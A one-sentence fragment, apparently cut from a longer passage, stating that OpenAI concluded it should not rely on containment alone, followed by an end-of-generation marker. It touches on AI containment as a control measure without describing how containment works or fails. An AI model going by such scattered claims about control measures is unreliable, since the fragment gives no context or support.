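OpenAI to conclude that it should not rely on containment alone.
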